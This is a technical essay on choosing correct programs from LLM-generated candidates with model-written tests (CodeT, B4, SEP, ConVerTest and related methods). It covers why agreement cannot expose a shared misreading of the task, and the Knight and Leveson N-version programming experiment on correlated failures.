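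Suppose an account holds that *k* of the *N* programs and *l* of the *M* tests are correct. Under that account, wrong programs met correct tests *m*₁ times and passed *n*₁ times, and they met wrong tests *m*₀ times and passed *n*₀ times. Its score is

B(*n*₁ + 1, *m*₁ − *n*₁ + 1) × B(*n*₀ + 1, *m*₀ − *n*₀ + β) × B(*k* + α, *N* − *k* + 1) × B(*l* + α, *M* − *l* + 1).

The four Beta functions give B4 its name. The number α favours large consensus sets, much as CodeT does. The number β expresses the belief that θ₀ is small, and a larger β makes the belief stronger. With both set to 10, the example gives these scores:

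| Set taken to be correct | Wrong programs passing correct tests | Wrong programs passing wrong tests | CodeT score | B4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 1 and 2, tests 1–3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 6 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| Program 3, tests 2–5 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 4 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Program 4, tests 3 and 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 2 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The correct set comes out ahead by a factor of about ten, mainly because it leaves fewer results to chance. If programs 1 and 2 are correct, their ten results follow with certainty and only the other two programs' ten results are left to chance, compared with fifteen results if only program 3 is correct.

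The belief about θ₀ counts against the correct set in this example because the two wrong programs passed the wrong tests three times out of four. Chen, Hong and colleagues used much stronger settings in their experiments, with α at 1,000 and β at 10,000 or more. With α = 1,000 and β = 10,000, program 3 wins on this small table by a factor of almost 60. This isn't a fair trial of the method, because they chose those settings for tables with up to 100 programs and hundreds of tests. But it shows how much the result can depend on a belief about θ₀ that doesn't come from the table.

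Chen, Hong and colleagues found some evidence for this belief. They measured θ₀ on HumanEval with five models and found it close to zero for most tasks, while θ₁ took almost any value. θ₁ can be high because an input often fails to expose an error, but θ₀ is usually low because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if it returns the same wrong value that the test expects. A misreading shared by the program and the test produces this match. The researchers acknowledge that θ₀ can rise when a model misinterprets a task. They suggest a larger β for such cases, but in their own formula a larger β corresponds to a smaller θ₀, so β should be smaller instead.

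### When more samples help

Chen, Hong and colleagues also proved when MaxPass and CodeT succeed. A correct program passes every correct test. A wrong program fails a share 1 − θ₁ of those tests but gains ground by passing a share θ₀ of the wrong ones. On average it overtakes the correct program when

θ₀ × (number of wrong tests) > (1 − θ₁) × (number of correct tests).

One simulation used typical values from CodeGen, an open model of the time. In it, 30% of tests were correct, and a wrong program passed a correct test with probability θ₁ = 0.4 and a wrong test with probability θ₀ = 0.1. With nine correct tests and 21 wrong ones, a correct program passes 9 and an average wrong program passes 5.7. If a misreading raised θ₀ to 0.5, the average wrong program would pass 14.1 tests, and MaxPass, which picks the program that passes the most tests, would nearly always choose a wrong one.

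As the number of correct tests grows, the accuracy of MaxPass approaches 100% exponentially fast, provided θ₁ is below 1. Adding more wrong programs while keeping the tests fixed drives accuracy towards zero, because eventually some wrong program passes as many tests as the correct ones by luck.

CodeT is less likely to choose a program that passes many tests by accident, since such a program will seldom have others in its group. Its theorem holds the tests fixed. Suppose a share *c* of the programs a model writes are correct and pass *C* tests, while a share *w* fall into one particular wrong group and pass *W* tests. As the number of programs grows, the chance that the wrong group outscores the correct one approaches zero if *cC* is greater than *wW*, and 100% if *wW* is greater.

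When correct programs are too rare, sampling more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose the wrong group, because a larger sample more closely reflects the model's usual behaviour on the task. If the model usually misreads the task, a small sample may still lead CodeT to the right group by chance, but a large one won't.

Under B4's assumptions, *w* should be tiny. If each of 30 test results were a coin toss, a wrong program would match any given row of the table about one time in a billion. But two programs based on the same misreading can match on every test, so *w* may be far larger than the model allows for. The B4 paper acknowledges that similar errors would correlate the results of different programs, and leaves that case to future work.

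Their experiments on APPS, with the Codex model code-davinci-002, show how well each method performs as correct programs become rarer. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each method selected a correct program. It covers only tasks on which the model wrote both correct and wrong programs.

| APPS level | Random choice | Largest group | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 (range of three settings) |
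|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 36.2 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 59.5 | 63.7–64.4 |
| Interview | 15.6 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 40.4–41.1 |
| Competition | 7.9 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

The method in the "largest group" column ranks programs only by how many others pass the same tests. It beats random choice on introductory tasks but does less than half as well as random choice on competition tasks. Most programs for competition tasks are wrong, and enough of them are wrong in the same way to form the largest group. Even CodeT is hardly better than MaxPass on these tasks. B4 gained most on them, because its prior for θ₀ can make up for how few programs are correct.

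### CodeT's results and its failures

In its best-known result, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved with a single submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8%, using code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested. The 65.8% score was more than 20 points above the previous best. The models are long out of date, but the comparison between ways of selecting a program is still informative.

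| Method | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 33.5% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Largest group by outputs | 39.6% | 41.6% | 55.1% |
| Largest group by tests passed | 41.2% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| Most tests passed | 29.9% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| CodeT | 44.5% | 50.2% | 65.8% |

For the two weaker models, choosing by tests alone was worse than not choosing at all. Clustering by outputs suffered from trivial programs, such as those that return zero or nothing whatever the input, because they produce the same outputs and so form a large group. Few of these programs pass the generated tests, so CodeT gives them low scores. The tests' expected outputs, though many are wrong, therefore provide information that agreement among programs can't.

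The gains were much smaller on harder problems. CodeT raised the success rate from 1.8% to 2.2% on the competition level of APPS, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems.

A wrong test does no harm to this method if every program fails it. Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if at least one generated program passes it but the benchmark's own solution fails it. A toxic test adds only to the score of a wrong group. The Codex models wrote a smaller proportion of toxic tests than the two weaker open models in the study, and CodeT helped most where the tests were good. Replacing a weak model's tests with those of code-davinci-002 also improved selection.

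On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program, but CodeT didn't rank a correct one first. The model wrote a correct program for about 127 tasks, so selection failed on roughly two in five of the tasks where it could have succeeded. Chen and colleagues examined these failures by hand. They attributed 80% of them, or about 42 tasks, to the model's failure to understand the description, and the other 20% to ambiguous descriptions, corner cases that the tests missed, missing import statements and similar problems.

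In `sort_array`, one of the 53 tasks, four programs add every value, which is a misreading of the task, and they passed 138 tests. Three programs correctly add only the first and last values, and they passed 158. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives 552 for the misreading and 474 for the correct reading. Using the square root of the number of programs instead gives 276 and just under 274, so the correct group would have won if the other had passed two fewer tests.

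The correct group passed more tests, so choosing between these two groups by tests alone would have given the right answer. The misreading was selected because its group had one more program. By the theorem on CodeT, if 4% and 3% were this model's true rates for the two kinds of program, sampling thousands more would lead to the same error. The counts are too small to tell whether they are the true rates. A second batch of 100 programs from the same description might have reversed the result.

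In another failure, the task asks for the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The programs in the top group start a new sum whenever the running total is negative, which is part of a well-known method for finding the *largest* sum. For the list `[-1, -2]` they return −2, but the correct answer is −3, the sum of the whole list. This group had 16 programs and 102 tests, while the correct group had 7 programs and 96 tests, so no rule that rewards more programs and more tests could have chosen correctly between the two.

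CodeT does best when the number of programs in a group and the number of tests they pass can correct for each other. In a task about detecting when a bank balance falls below zero, six wrong programs checked only for a withdrawal and passed 255 tests. The 79 correct programs passed only 248, but CodeT ranked them first because there were more of them. In a task about removing vowels, 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, while 41 programs that didn't handle capital letters passed 147. CodeT ranked the correct group first, by 947 to 941, because it multiplies the tests passed by the square root of the number of programs. Multiplying by the number itself would have put the wrong group first, by 6,027 to 5,270.

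### Counting partial agreement

CodeT treats two programs as agreeing only if they pass exactly the same tests. *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) calls this hard agreement and compares it with a soft version. The soft similarity of two programs is the share of tests on which they get the same result, pass or fail. Soft CodeT scores a program by adding up its similarity to every candidate and multiplying the total by the share of tests it passes.

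With many tests, hard agreement discards a lot of information. Two programs that have a 90% chance of getting the same result on each test will match on all of 50 independent tests only about once in 200 attempts, and otherwise they count as completely different. Menet and colleagues proved that with *m* sampled test suites, the soft estimate's signal-to-noise ratio is at least *m*² times higher than the hard estimate's, or at least 100 times higher with ten suites. They define this ratio as the square of an estimate's mean divided by its variance.

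The experiments used ten programs and ten test suites per task. On 143 quantum-computing tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 42.0% with a randomly chosen program, 51.3% with hard CodeT and 54.1% with soft CodeT. A soft form of MaxPass, which scores each program only by the share of tests it passes, also reached 54.1%. With Qwen3-235B, soft MaxPass beat B4 on the same tasks, 63.2% to 60.6%, and on the hardest BigCodeBench tasks, 35.4% to 33.2%. The two methods tied on LeetCode puzzles.

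The theorem concerns how precisely a small sample measures agreement, so it doesn't guarantee a correct choice. In the table of four programs and five tests, soft CodeT picks program 3, which is wrong. Multiplying total similarity by the number of tests passed gives 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 for each correct program and 2.4 × 4 = 9.6 for program 3. Hard CodeT ignores the partial agreement between the two wrong programs, but in soft CodeT that agreement is enough to change the outcome. The experiments suggest that the soft version helps more often than it harms, but it can't distinguish wrong programs that resemble one another from correct ones that do.

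Menet and colleagues also studied models that revise their programs after seeing test results, and argue that an ambiguous description limits how much running code can help, however much of it the model runs. They let Qwen3-235B revise its work over ten rounds, using either its own tests or the benchmark's correct ones. On the BigCodeBench tasks, its final score was 30.7 points lower with its own tests. On the LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked examples, the choice of tests made almost no difference. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because only about 40% of the tests the model wrote for BigCodeBench were valid, compared with more than 70% on the other two benchmarks.

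### Searching for inputs that separate programs

Generated tests may miss the inputs on which two programs differ. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for such inputs with a method called SEP. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown values and records the conditions that lead to each result. A solver then looks for an input that makes two programs return different outputs. SEP puts the programs into separate groups if the solver finds one, and treats them as equivalent if it finds none within a time limit.

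In one task, all ten candidate programs passed the examples in the description. The solver then found a list, `[0, 0, -1]`, for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. After all the comparisons, SEP had sorted the programs into four groups. The largest contained seven programs, all correct.

SEP picks from the largest group and uses no generated tests, so it would seem to have the same weakness as any majority vote. But it first removes every program that fails a worked example from the task description. Averaged over seven models with ten candidates each, the results were:

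| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| SEP without the worked examples | about 78.2% | about 60.7% |

Without the examples, SEP falls slightly below CodeT, so the examples seem to account for its advantage. Removing them also raised the number of cases in which most programs in the largest group were wrong, from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. Cho and colleagues explain that a confident misinterpretation can lead independently sampled programs to the same wrong behaviour. Comparing those programs more thoroughly then shows only that they are equivalent. The examples help because they come from the task's author rather than the model. In `sort_array`, the example with expected output `[6,5,4,3,2,1,0]` would alone have removed all four programs in the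 winning group.

### Using the chosen program to filter tests

Agreement can also select tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) describes ConVerTest, a method that needs no existing code. The model proposes test scenarios without expected outputs, completes each scenario several times, and keeps the most common completion. Separately, it writes candidate programs, questions its own drafts, and revises them. ConVerTest then picks one program using the CodeT score with the square root, and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

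The researchers called a test valid if the benchmark's own solution passed it. They ran the method on the harder part of BigCodeBench and on LBPP, a set of 161 handwritten Python problems. The table shows the share of valid tests before and after the final filter.

| Model | BigCodeBench-Hard | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 76% → 91% | 73% → 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 86% | 77% → 84% |
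| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 51% → 90% | 53% → 84% |

The filter kept between 89% and 96% of the valid tests. It did much better than test generators that filter on faulty code, because a program chosen by wide agreement is more often correct than an arbitrary one.

Between 9% and 16% of the tests in the final suites are still invalid. Each one passes on the chosen program, which is why the filter kept it, but fails on the benchmark's solution, so the two programs must behave differently on that input. These invalid tests are therefore concentrated in tasks where the vote picked a wrong program. In those tasks, the filter also deletes any valid test that would have exposed the wrong program.

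Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. The largest group, 28%, checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. Another 19% misused a library function, 15% got the described logic wrong, 12% got an edge case wrong, and 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The researchers expect their filter to catch such mistakes because the revised programs should follow the description closely. That is plausible for a requirement that the model added in one test and nowhere else, but less so for an ambiguous description, since the same model works from that description when it writes the programs and when it questions its own drafts.

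## Why pass and fail results cannot reveal a shared misreading

CodeT, B4 and ConVerTest all treat agreement between programs and tests as a sign that both are right. How reliable that sign is depends on whether the mistakes in the programs and the tests are related. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Take a single input. The program's output is wrong with probability *p*, the test's expected output is wrong with probability *q*, and the two mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If both are wrong, they give the same value with probability 1/*k*, where *k* is roughly the number of plausible wrong answers. The test passes if both are right or if both are wrong in the same way, so

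P(code right given a pass) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *pq*/*k*].

With *p* = *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this is 0.49 / 0.499, or 0.98. Even though 30% of the tests are wrong, one pass raises the chance that the program is right from 70% to 98%.

Now let the model misread the task with probability *m* = 0.2, and let the program and the test both follow the same wrong reading when it does. Each still makes the same slips as before. On an input where the readings give different outputs, a program and a test without slips will now agree on a wrong value. A pass has probability 0.499 under either reading, so observing one doesn't change the odds of a misreading. Those odds stay at 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that the code is right falls to 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.79. (A slip could turn a misread answer back into the right one, but rarely enough to ignore.)

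More tests from the same source barely help. If any slip in the program would affect every input, a second passing test raises the figure to 0.799, and a third raises it to almost exactly 0.8. The figure cannot exceed 1 − *m*, because the extra tests rule out slips but don't change the chance of a misreading.

The limit depends on the model misreading the task in both the program and the test. If the two misreadings were independent and each happened 20% of the time, both the program and the test would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. Ignoring slips, 94% of passes would then come from the right reading, and with many samples the majority would follow it. So *m* is best understood as the share of tasks that the model misreads nearly every time.

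Sion and April (2026) warn in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when two agents run the same model, the one writing the tests may misread the task in the same way as the one writing the code, even if it never sees that code.

Using several different models should make *m* smaller, but some of it remains. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives the chance that *M* separately trained models all give the same wrong answer, and calls it a floor that no agreement signal can detect:

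floor = *s*^*M* × ∏ [(1 − *a*)*h* + *j*] / (*h* + *j*), for *j* = 0 to *M* − 1, with *h* = 1/ρ − 1.

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that the models tend to share. Four models that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.16% of questions if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 7%, and if *s* is also 0.9, they would all give the same wrong answer 4.6% of the time. Liu measured a floor of zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, 3% on graduate science questions and 14% on a ten-option multiple-choice test. Multiple choice inflates the last figure because it offers few wrong answers.

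### Two worlds with the same pass/fail table

When a model reads a task in two ways, the table of pass and fail results shows two groups of programs. Suppose 60 of 100 programs follow reading A and 40 follow reading B, the tests divide in the same proportions, and every program passes only the tests based on its own reading. The table would be the same whichever reading the task's author intended. A selector can choose the larger group, but only by assuming that the model usually reads tasks correctly.

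*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) proves a similar result within B4's own statistical model, which includes only the probabilities of being right and of passing, not readings. The proof constructs two worlds, each with two tests and any number of programs. A parameter ε sets the proportions, and the figures below use ε = 0.01.

In the first world, both tests are right, and 96% of the programs are correct and pass both. The other 4% pass each test independently with probability one half, so they add 1% of all programs to each of the four rows of the table.

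In the second world, both tests are wrong, and correct programs fail both. Only 0.99% of programs are correct. A wrong program passes each test with probability 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, as we would expect if almost every program and both tests followed the same misreading.

| Result on the two tests | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 97% (96% correct, 1% wrong) | 97% (all wrong) |
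| Passes only the first | 1% (all wrong) | 1% (all wrong) |
| Passes only the second | 1% (all wrong) | 1% (all wrong) |
| Fails both | 1% (all wrong) | 1% (0.99% correct, 0.01% wrong) |

The four row frequencies are exactly the same in both worlds. Because the programs are independent draws, each possible pass/fail table has the same probability in both worlds, no matter how many programs the model writes.

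Any method that uses only the table must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose it picks a program that passes both tests with probability *u* and one that fails both with probability *v*. About 99% of the programs that pass both are correct in the first world, and about 99% of those that fail both are correct in the second. The method therefore succeeds at a rate of 0.99*u* in the first world and 0.99*v* in the second. Since *u* and *v* add up to at most 1, the lower of the two rates can't exceed 49.5%. With many programs, choosing between the two groups by coin toss comes as close to that limit as any such method can.

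MaxPass always picks from the programs that pass both tests, so it succeeds 99% of the time in the first world and never in the second. B4 makes the same choice with any realistic number of programs, because its default settings assign the second world a very low probability. Cai also proves that B4 switches to the programs that fail both tests once there are enough programs, but in a numerical check with a smaller ε, this took about four billion programs.

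B4 assumes that at least one program is correct, which could help distinguish the two worlds. In the second world, 37% of batches of 100 programs contain no correct program, so learning that a batch does contain one would make the first world somewhat more likely. But the table doesn't include that fact, so someone would have to supply it. With 1,000 programs, knowing it would barely help, because nearly every batch in either world contains a correct program.

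Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, nevertheless offer a criterion for distinguishing informative from misleading tests using only the table. Their method holds out one test and ranks the programs by the other tests they pass. It then measures how often a program that passes the held-out test ranks above one that fails it, counting ties as half. A score above 0.5 marks the test as informative. They prove that the expected score is

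0.5 + [π(1 − π) / *r*(1 − *r*)] × (*A* − 0.5) × δ,

where π is the share of correct programs and *r* is the share of programs that pass the test. *A* is the chance that the other tests rank a correct program above a wrong one, and δ is how much likelier correct programs are than wrong ones to pass the held-out test.

In Cai's first world, the added term is 1.96 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.245. In the second, *A* − 0.5 and δ are both negative, so the term is again positive: 0.50 × (−0.495) × (−0.990) = 0.245. Every test therefore scores 0.745 in both worlds, even though the tests favour correct programs in the first and wrong programs in the second.

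Sun and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that tests are informative on average, which they find is true for most tasks. The assumption helps overall. With programs and tests by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best version of their method picked a correct program on 84.2% of HumanEval tasks, against 80.5% for counting passes. That version doesn't formally require the assumption, but it also uses only the table of pass and fail results, so it would pick the same program in both cases.

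### More exact inference

B4's score is a shortcut, because for each group it weighs only the scenario in which all of the group's programs are right and all others are wrong. A user wants the single program most likely to be right, and that means adding up every scenario in which that program is right, including those where only some of its group are. For a group of *n* programs, Cai shows that the exact weight of each member is

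∑ C(*n* − 1, ℓ − 1) × *w*(ℓ), for ℓ = 1 to *n*,

where *w*(ℓ) is the weight of a scenario with ℓ particular members right, and C(*n* − 1, ℓ − 1) counts the ways to choose the other ℓ − 1.

The two calculations can lead to different choices. Suppose one program fails both of two tests, two pass only the second, and one passes both. With no prior preference about any of the model's parameters, B4's shortcut ties the first program with the last. The exact calculation ranks the middle two higher, giving each a 36% chance of being right, compared with 27% for the first or last.

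Cai then compared them on real tables from two archives. The first had 807 tables, of which 497 came from repository tasks. The other 310 came from 155 function-writing tasks, each included twice, once with all its generated tests and once with only the tests that a reference program passes. The second archive had 1,345 tables of 16 programs each, from a system that revises code and tests together. Cai settled the plan for the second archive before downloading its records.

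| | First archive | Second archive |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at B4's three default settings | 2,421 | 4,035 |
| Choices changed | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons across 80 settings | 64,560 | 107,600 |
| Choices changed | 67 | 85 |
| Better / worse / no difference | 9 / 19 / 39 | 4 / 5 / 76 |

B4's default settings assign a high probability to programs being correct, so the case where every program in the group is correct contributes most of the sum. For ten programs, the exact calculation can raise a group's score by at most about 2.5%, and the differences between groups' scores were nearly always larger than that.

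This shows that B4's shortcut wasn't what limited it, though the tables may still have held further information. A bigger obstacle in the second archive was that none of the 16 programs passed the held-out tests in 774 of the 1,345 tables, so no selector could have succeeded in those cases. In one of these tables, from a programming contest, B4's shortcut chose a wrong program that passed all 15 generated tests. The exact calculation, at a non-default setting, switched to a group of 12 programs that passed only one of those tests and were also wrong.

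### How often wrong programs pass wrong tests

Cai's second world may look far-fetched because a wrong program there passes a wrong test 99% of the time, while Chen, Hong and colleagues measured rates close to zero on most HumanEval tasks. *UCoder* (2025), which looks for the largest cluster of programs with matching results, relies on the same pattern: "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

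That pattern can hold for most tasks and still fail badly on a few. Suppose wrong programs pass wrong tests 1% of the time on 95 tasks out of 100, and 90% of the time on the five tasks that the model misreads. The average is about 5.5%, and a chart of all 100 tasks would show a tall peak near zero. A setting based on that peak would make the selector favor the misreading on those five tasks. The rate for a single task is also an average, over every pair of a wrong program and a wrong test, so it can stay low when only a few programs share the misreading. In `sort_array`, four such programs were enough for the selector to choose the misreading.

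In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured the errors that go undetected when programs agree. They had 16 models write ten programs for each HumanEval and MBPP task and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the chance of a disagreement is at most twice the chance of an error. The disagreement rate therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate but no upper bound.

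Comparing the programs' outputs revealed disagreement on 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of the HumanEval ones, but none on the remaining tasks, about a third. On tasks with no observed disagreement, the error averaged 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% across all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. With GPT-4o, writing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised detection on MBPP from 72% to 81%. These comparisons used the programs' outputs, which carry more information than passes and failures. Some of the missed errors will be ordinary bugs that all ten programs share rather than misreadings, and a few may be mistakes in the benchmark's own solutions.

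There is also evidence that *m* can be small. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services, five times each, from specifications with ten requirements. All 15 programs were correct, and they found no shared misreading. If the runs were independent, 15 successes would still be compatible with a misreading rate of up to 18%, and they cover only three specifications. After a pilot, Sion and April had also rewritten one specification to state four subtle points precisely, and they suggest that precise specifications may have suppressed the problem.

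*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found a similar pattern in competitive programming. It had Gemini 3 Pro judge solution outlines written by language models, and serious misunderstandings of the problem were less common than errors in the algorithm, though more frequent for open-weight models. That ranking is only weakly supported. The judge and a human expert agreed in 20 of 22 cases on whether an outline got details of the problem wrong, but this was no better than chance because nearly all the verdicts were the same. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of CodeT's failures to misunderstood descriptions, but they started from the tasks where selection failed, which is where misreadings should be most common.

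### What adds information

Cai notes that the proof doesn't cover methods that read the source code, use tests with verified labels, or choose tests based on earlier results. Anyone who verifies that either test is right knows which of the two worlds they are in and can pick a correct program 99% of the time.

The same applies to the calculation with *m* = 0.2. Suppose a program has passed enough of the model's own tests to rule out slips, so the probability that it is correct is 0.8. If the readings give different outputs on half of all inputs, as they roughly do in `sort_array`, passing one test with a verified expected output raises that probability to 0.89. Passing five raises it to 0.99, whereas passing five hundred more of the model's own tests would leave it at 0.8.

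Reading the source helps if the reader knows what the task requires. A person who does can see that a loop wrongly adds every value in the list, but a model that has misread the description will find nothing wrong with the loop. Similarly, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Coding Triangle* that, on 200 contest problems, giving models their own written analysis of a problem hardly improved their code, while analyses written by people improved it considerably.

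If the expected outputs for new inputs come from the same misreading, those inputs add columns to the table without revealing the misreading. But when two candidates return different lists for `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`, somebody can show both lists to the person who set the task and ask which is right. This requires at least one candidate that follows the other reading.

Menet and colleagues split the total shortfall from a perfect solution into two parts to derive their limit on what models can gain from running code. The first part reflects what the model can learn by running code, and it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The second is Δ × the number of rounds, where Δ is the loss in each round caused by what the task description leaves open. Adding information to the description can reduce Δ. When they added an explanation of the benchmark's real tests, with examples, to their quantum-computing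 tasks, Qwen3-235B's improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

Menet and colleagues propose estimating Δ from how often the programs from a model's last few rounds behave differently, and asking the user for clarification when the estimate is high. The estimate was 27.1% on BigCodeBench's hardest tasks and 11.7% on the quantum-computing tasks, while Δ measured with the real tests was 30.7% and 16.1%. Both estimates are too low, and a shared misreading would cause an error in that direction. If all the programs follow the same wrong reading, they behave alike, so the estimate is zero and the user isn't asked for clarification.

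A model can also look for ambiguities in the specification, without waiting for programs to disagree. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one of their specifications. A second instance of Claude, which saw the specification but not the code, asked in four of five runs what "case-insensitive" should mean for characters outside basic English text. In three of five, it asked whether the identifier that prevents duplicate payments could be empty. The instance that wrote the code and its tests never raised either point, and neither did GPT-5.5 when it replaced the second instance. Someone who knows what the service is for still has to answer the questions.

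## How often separately written programs make the same mistake

Long before language models wrote code, engineers were asking whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If one version has a bug, the others should outvote it.

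On paper the gain is enormous. If three versions each fail on a share *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on a share

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three versions of a program fail independently, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) works through this example and points out that the result is meaningless if the failures are not independent.

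Working out correct outputs for control software is slow and expensive, so some engineers also proposed using agreement as a test oracle. They would run two versions on many inputs and treat an output as correct whenever the two agreed. Two early experiments checked their own programs this way, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared. CodeT relies on much the same assumption about agreement. Systems in service used pairs of programs more cautiously, as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two flap-control programs disconnected the system. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

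### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

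The researchers had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. The students could not discuss the work with each other. They received 15 inputs with expected outputs for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

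The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already run on several million cases in the earlier experiment. This comparison would have missed a mistake common to all 28 programs, but finding one could only have strengthened the result.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs:

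| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some coincidences would happen by chance. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, independence gives the probability that no version fails, *P*₀, and that exactly one does, *P*₁:

*P*₀ = ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ), *P*₁ = ∑ *p*ᵢ*P*₀ / (1 − *p*ᵢ).

The probability of a coincidence is then *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over *n* inputs we should see about *nP* coincidences, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment, puts at 127. For the observed number *K*, the test statistic is

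*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

The gap is even wider for larger groups. If failures were independent, the expected number of inputs on which three or more versions failed together would be about 0.5 out of a million. The actual number was 704. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and version 20 on 936, so by chance they would have failed together on about two. They failed together on 325, although they were written at different universities.

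About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That is valid in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so the two comparisons gave different results in borderline cases. Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

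Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. So programmers can make the same mistake even when they all understand what the task asks for. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found that even apparently different errors could produce failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of the program (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990).

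### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and said that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that those tests were only an entry check, run after the students' own testing, and that the students' programs were more reliable than the critics' own. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), though they acknowledged that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs.

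The critics also said that their own experiments had come out differently. A UCLA study with six versions in six languages had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence, and the UCLA team had not published the failures. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test for independence, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

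Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions produce *similar* wrong outputs, whereas the experiment had counted any joint failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority has also failed. Joseph's distinction matters when agreement serves as an oracle, because comparing two versions reveals a joint failure only if their wrong outputs differ. It changes little in this experiment because each of the 241 results is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same result must agree on it. The researchers repeated the voting result by result and got the same outcome.

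The reply also gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three versions. Voting therefore made the programs about 17 times more reliable, compared with roughly 600 times if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson claimed that predictions based on independence could be far too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless.

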